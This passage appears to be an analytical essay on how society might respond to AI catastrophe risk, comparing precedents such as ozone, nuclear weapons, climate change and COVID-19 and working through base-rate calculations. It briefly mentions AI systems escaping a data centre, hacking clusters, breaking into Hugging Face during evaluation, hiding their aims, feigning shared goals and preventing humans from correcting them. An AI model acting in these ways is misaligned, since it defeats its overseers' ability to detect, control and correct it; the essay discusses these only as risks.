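One sceptic's low forecast depended on other people's high ones, because the sceptic reasoned that the more people worry about AI, the more likely a serious response becomes. The sceptic found it "interesting (and perhaps unwise)" to be more confident than the safety researchers that their work would succeed. If those researchers had adopted the sceptic's forecast, they would have worried less, and the reason for the forecast would have weakened.

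### Whether people will pay attention

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many stories about AI risk assume an "inattentive humanity", one that fails to notice the danger or does little about it. One of his examples was a scenario published in 2022 by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which one AI helps somebody make a virus that kills about a thousand people, another tries to escape from its data centre, and a third hacks a large computer cluster. The public forgets each incident within days, as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, commented that people would react much more strongly, because oil spills are familiar, while these harms would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

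Barnett thought events already supported Schubert's view. In 2023 leading scientists signed a statement that AI might cause extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and Britain hosted an international summit, although AI had done little damage. Barnett expected regulation to grow stricter as systems improved, and gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated environment, for example, or check its answers with a separate lie detector.

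The best-known argument on the other side is six years older. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish in front of others, even when they think the fire may be real. A fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he argued that no event would ever do the same for advanced AI. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he wrote that people who won't act without an alarm will act too late to help much in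 the best case, and "after it's essentially over" in the average case.

Part of that forecast turned out to be wrong. By 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly warning of extinction, so a minister who repeated the warning risked little ridicule. Barnett traces the mistake to a scenario Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate, in which a small team builds a powerful AI in a basement and the public has nothing to react to until the last weeks. Instead, companies sold increasingly capable systems to millions of people for years. Nobody can yet check the other part of the forecast, which is about whether people will act *in time*.

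Barnett's evidence is also dated, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Like forecasts of American climate laws, Barnett's forecast should include a probability that the rules will last.

Another objection concerns the quality of the rules. Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that would catch a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Barnett doubted this prediction because he expected researchers to demonstrate such deception in the laboratory and regulators to learn from the results. But he conceded that no normal amount of regulation might be enough if the problem is hard. He worried more about hasty, badly designed laws than about inaction, and cited as a precedent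 the American copyright law of 1998, which banned bypassing copy protection even for people who copied nothing illegally. By this point the two sides mostly agree that governments will do something.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew a gloomier lesson from COVID-19. Her *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written in the spring of 2020, compares the pandemic with a *slow takeoff*, in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it gradually enough for people to see it happening. Governments had the chance to learn from earlier epidemics, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem, but they failed to apply the lessons of SARS, and many wasted February instead of buying protective equipment and tests. Journalists were still comparing the virus with ordinary flu in March.

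A reader objected that the pandemic, which went from first reports to global emergency in weeks, was more like a fast takeoff. Krakovna partly agreed, replying that the reaction of 2020 was the better parallel for a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparations of the years before it for a slow one. This seems right, but her examples all come from before the lockdowns. Extending the comparison by a month would have included a public response far larger than planners had thought possible.

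The reactions of 2026 give some support to Schubert and Barnett. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August that agents OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is roughly the kind of incident Hobbhahn imagined. OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September, the Associated Press reported, it stopped training its latest models until it had added safeguards. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar measure, halting a category of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. These pauses were execution without commitment, since OpenAI chose them and can end them. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is a commitment, covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no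 legal force. New York's RAISE Act is a binding state commitment, but it takes effect in January 2027, so its execution has hardly begun. By early October 2026 nobody could show that any of these steps had reduced the danger of a catastrophe.

### Six features that decide whether a precedent transfers

Participants in the 2023 study picked the precedents that suited their case. A better way to choose is to ask whether the features that made people respond well or badly to an earlier danger are also present for AI. Six seem to matter most:

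- whether the danger does visible harm early on;
- how much time people have to react;
- how many people or organisations have to act;
- whether a substitute exists for the dangerous thing;
- what it costs to go without it;
- whether people can correct their mistakes.

| Danger | Early visible harm | Time to react | Who had to act | Substitutes | Cost of restraint | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
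| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, from 1945 | Decades | A few dozen governments | Protection by allies, for some | Low for most | Sometimes possible |
| Ozone loss | Yes, from 1985 | Over a decade | A few producers and their governments | Yes | Low | Possible at regular reviews |
| Climate change | Yes, but gradual | Decades | Nearly every country | Some, and getting cheaper | High | Slow, because CO2 stays in the air |
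| Year 2000 problem | Mostly in tests | A few years | Each organisation for itself | Not needed | Moderate | Usually possible |
| COVID-19 | Yes, within weeks | Weeks | Every government and most people | None before vaccines | Very high, but temporary | Possible, at a cost in lives |
| Advanced AI | Some, but the worst could stay hidden | Disputed | A few companies now, perhaps many later | Weaker or more specialised systems | High, and probably rising | Possible at first, perhaps not later |

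No precedent matches AI in every column, and the entries for AI are disputed. But a precedent can be informative about one stage of the response even if it is misleading about the others.

COVID-19 is the most useful precedent for *recognition* because time was short and the evidence lagged behind the danger. Governments may face a similar delay with AI because companies test and use their most capable systems before anyone outside sees them. The parallel weakens once the harm is obvious, since full hospitals settled the argument about the virus within days, whereas an AI system that concealed its aims might give no such signal. Scientists could also measure ozone year after year, but nobody yet has an equally clear measure of how close AI systems are to escaping human control.

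An early disaster might play the same role as the ozone hole, and many people hope that a smaller accident would prompt governments to act before a larger one. The 2023 study tested this by asking how forecasters' risk estimates would change if, in two separate events before 2030, AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate about thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%. The concerned group gave conflicting answers. In the ten-minute forecasts, its median risk was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the longer forecasts on a similar question, the risk was 17% if they happened and again about 23% if they didn't. Different people answered the two questions, so the comparison is rough, but the conflict is understandable, because a disaster would show that the danger was greater than people had thought and also give them a reason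 to fight it.

For *commitment*, the nuclear record is useful because it covers both the many governments that went without a weapon they had doubts about and the two superpowers that kept weapons they relied on. The countries and companies that lead in AI are more like the superpowers, because they expect large profits and military advantages from it and each fears that a rival will go ahead. The small number of nuclear states is therefore a poor base rate for restraint among AI leaders. It is a better guide to whether countries without leading AI companies would agree to stay out of the race if they could be sure of sharing the benefits.

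The ozone treaty is a poor guide to whether AI companies would commit to stop building more general and capable systems, although people cite it more often than any other case. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell refrigerants that did the same job. An AI company that stopped would have only weaker systems to sell, and customers want the capability. The treaty might be a fair precedent for a narrower agreement, such as a ban on one dangerous AI training method that had a safer alternative at a similar price.

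Climate change is the best guide to *execution*, because restraint was also expensive, many countries had to act, and governments kept their promises only in part. Its record suggests that forecasters should expect governments to deliver only part of any pledge to control AI, with a real chance in the United States that the next election will reverse it. But the comparison may be too pessimistic while only a few companies can build the most capable systems, since they are easier to inspect than all the world's coal plants. If cheaper chips and published models allow hundreds of organisations to build such systems, the comparison will fit better.

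Fear of lawsuits sped up the Year 2000 repairs, and it also gives a company reason to fix an AI product that loses its customers' data. The company has a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe that mostly harms people who are not its customers, unless a law makes it liable. An agreement on AI would also need an independent check like the air measurements that exposed the CFC-11 violation, so that inspectors need not rely on company reports.

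COVID-19 vaccines and solar panels are the most encouraging precedents for carrying out a response, but in both cases engineers already had a method that worked on a small scale. AI safety researchers don't, and the study's participants seemed to recognize this. Both groups gave only a 5% chance to an agreed solution to alignment by 2030, though it would have reduced the concerned group's risk estimate more than any of the policies. Until such a method exists, the search for an AIDS vaccine is probably a better guide than the one for a COVID-19 vaccine.

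None of the five cases is a good guide to the last stage, *effect*, because people could correct their mistakes in all of them. The first ozone treaty, for example, was far too weak, but governments could tighten it. Sceptics argued that AI would also produce early failures that people could survive and learn from. Concerned participants expected that a sufficiently capable AI could prevent people from correcting it. If the concerned participants are right, the relevant question is how often people have dealt adequately with a new danger on the first attempt, which governments did not do with ozone.

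### What five cases say about the probability of a response

Suppose someone nevertheless uses the five cases as a response base rate. One to three of them met with an adequate response, so take two out of five. If every value of q, the probability of an adequate response, seemed equally likely before looking at the cases, then after k successes in n cases the average estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (2 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 43%

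The 90% interval runs from about 15% to 73%. Counting one success instead of two lowers the average to 29%, and counting three raises it to 57%. The calculation treats the five cases as a random sample of dangers like AI, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

To see how much this matters, let the business-as-usual risk r be 30% and let an adequate response leave a tenth of it, so that s is 0.1. The formula for the all-things-considered risk then simplifies to

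P = 30% × (1 − 0.9 × q)

| Probability of an adequate response (q) | Risk of catastrophe (P) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 15% | 26% |
| 20% | 24.6% |
| 43% | 18.4% |
| 73% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 3% |

In this illustration, moving q from 20% to 80%, a very large change of mind about how society would respond, cuts the risk to about a third. That would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it is small compared with the disagreement in the 2023 study, where the concerned group's median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Even someone certain of an adequate response would put the risk at 3%, which is 25 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Getting from 30% to 0.12% would take a response that is almost certain to happen and removes at least 99.6% of the danger.

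The sceptics must therefore have started from a much lower r, and they seem to have been more confident that the next few decades would be slow than that institutions would respond. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, compared with the concerned group's 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human well-being. They would probably not have said 30% if they thought that society would nearly always deal with AI adequately.

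So the historical record can do little to settle whether the risk by 2100 is nearer 20% or 0.1%. It is more useful to people who roughly agree on the danger but disagree about the response, such as the participant who went from 21% to 18% and the one who went from 60% to 30%.

### Why faster progress probably lowers q

Even the fastest technical response in the record, the COVID-19 vaccines, took nearly a year. Faster AI research does not make legislatures or treaty negotiators work faster.

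Having less time to respond to a warning raises the risk even if people are just as willing to act. Suppose an adequate response takes between two and ten years after the first clear warning, with every length in that range equally likely. If catastrophe would come ten years after the warning, the response always arrives in time. The chance that it arrives in time is 50% with six years, 25% with four and zero with two. Using the same r and s as before, the risk is 3% with ten years, 16.5% with six, about 23% with four and 30% with two.

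Shah's estimates have the same pattern. He first put the risk at 10% without action by longtermists and 5% with it, which means their effort would halve the risk. He then decided that he had neglected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, about which he was pessimistic. Including it added about five percentage points to the risk without longtermist action and about four points to the risk with it, so their effort would remove only about a fifth of the added risk.

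Faster progress could also help a little, because people notice sudden improvements more than gradual ones. Barnett thought the burst of activity in 2023 was mainly a reaction to impressive new language models. Gradual progress has its own dangers. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that in a slow takeoff, AI would already have changed the economy and society a great deal before it could threaten human survival. It concludes that slow progress is more likely to go well overall, but is not clearly safer in every respect. Slow progress also gives more developers time to catch up, so more of them have to behave well. In a discussion of Krakovna's post, one reader thought a slow takeoff might even be worse than a fast one, because the first safe AI systems would have too small a lead over unsafe ones.

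A lower q under fast progress seems more likely than a higher one, because every stage takes time and public alarm can shorten the stages only so far. Fast progress probably also raises r, since developers have less time to find faults. Averaging r and q separately then underestimates the risk. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely. With slow progress, r is 20% and q is 70%, and with fast progress, r is 40% and q is 15%. The averages are 30% and about 43%, the same as in the base-rate calculation, and they give a risk of about 18.5%. Calculating the risk for each future separately gives 7.4% and 34.6%, which average 21%. The two futures differ by much more than this modest correction of 2.5 points, and apart from COVID-19, the past cases all come from dangers that left people years to react.
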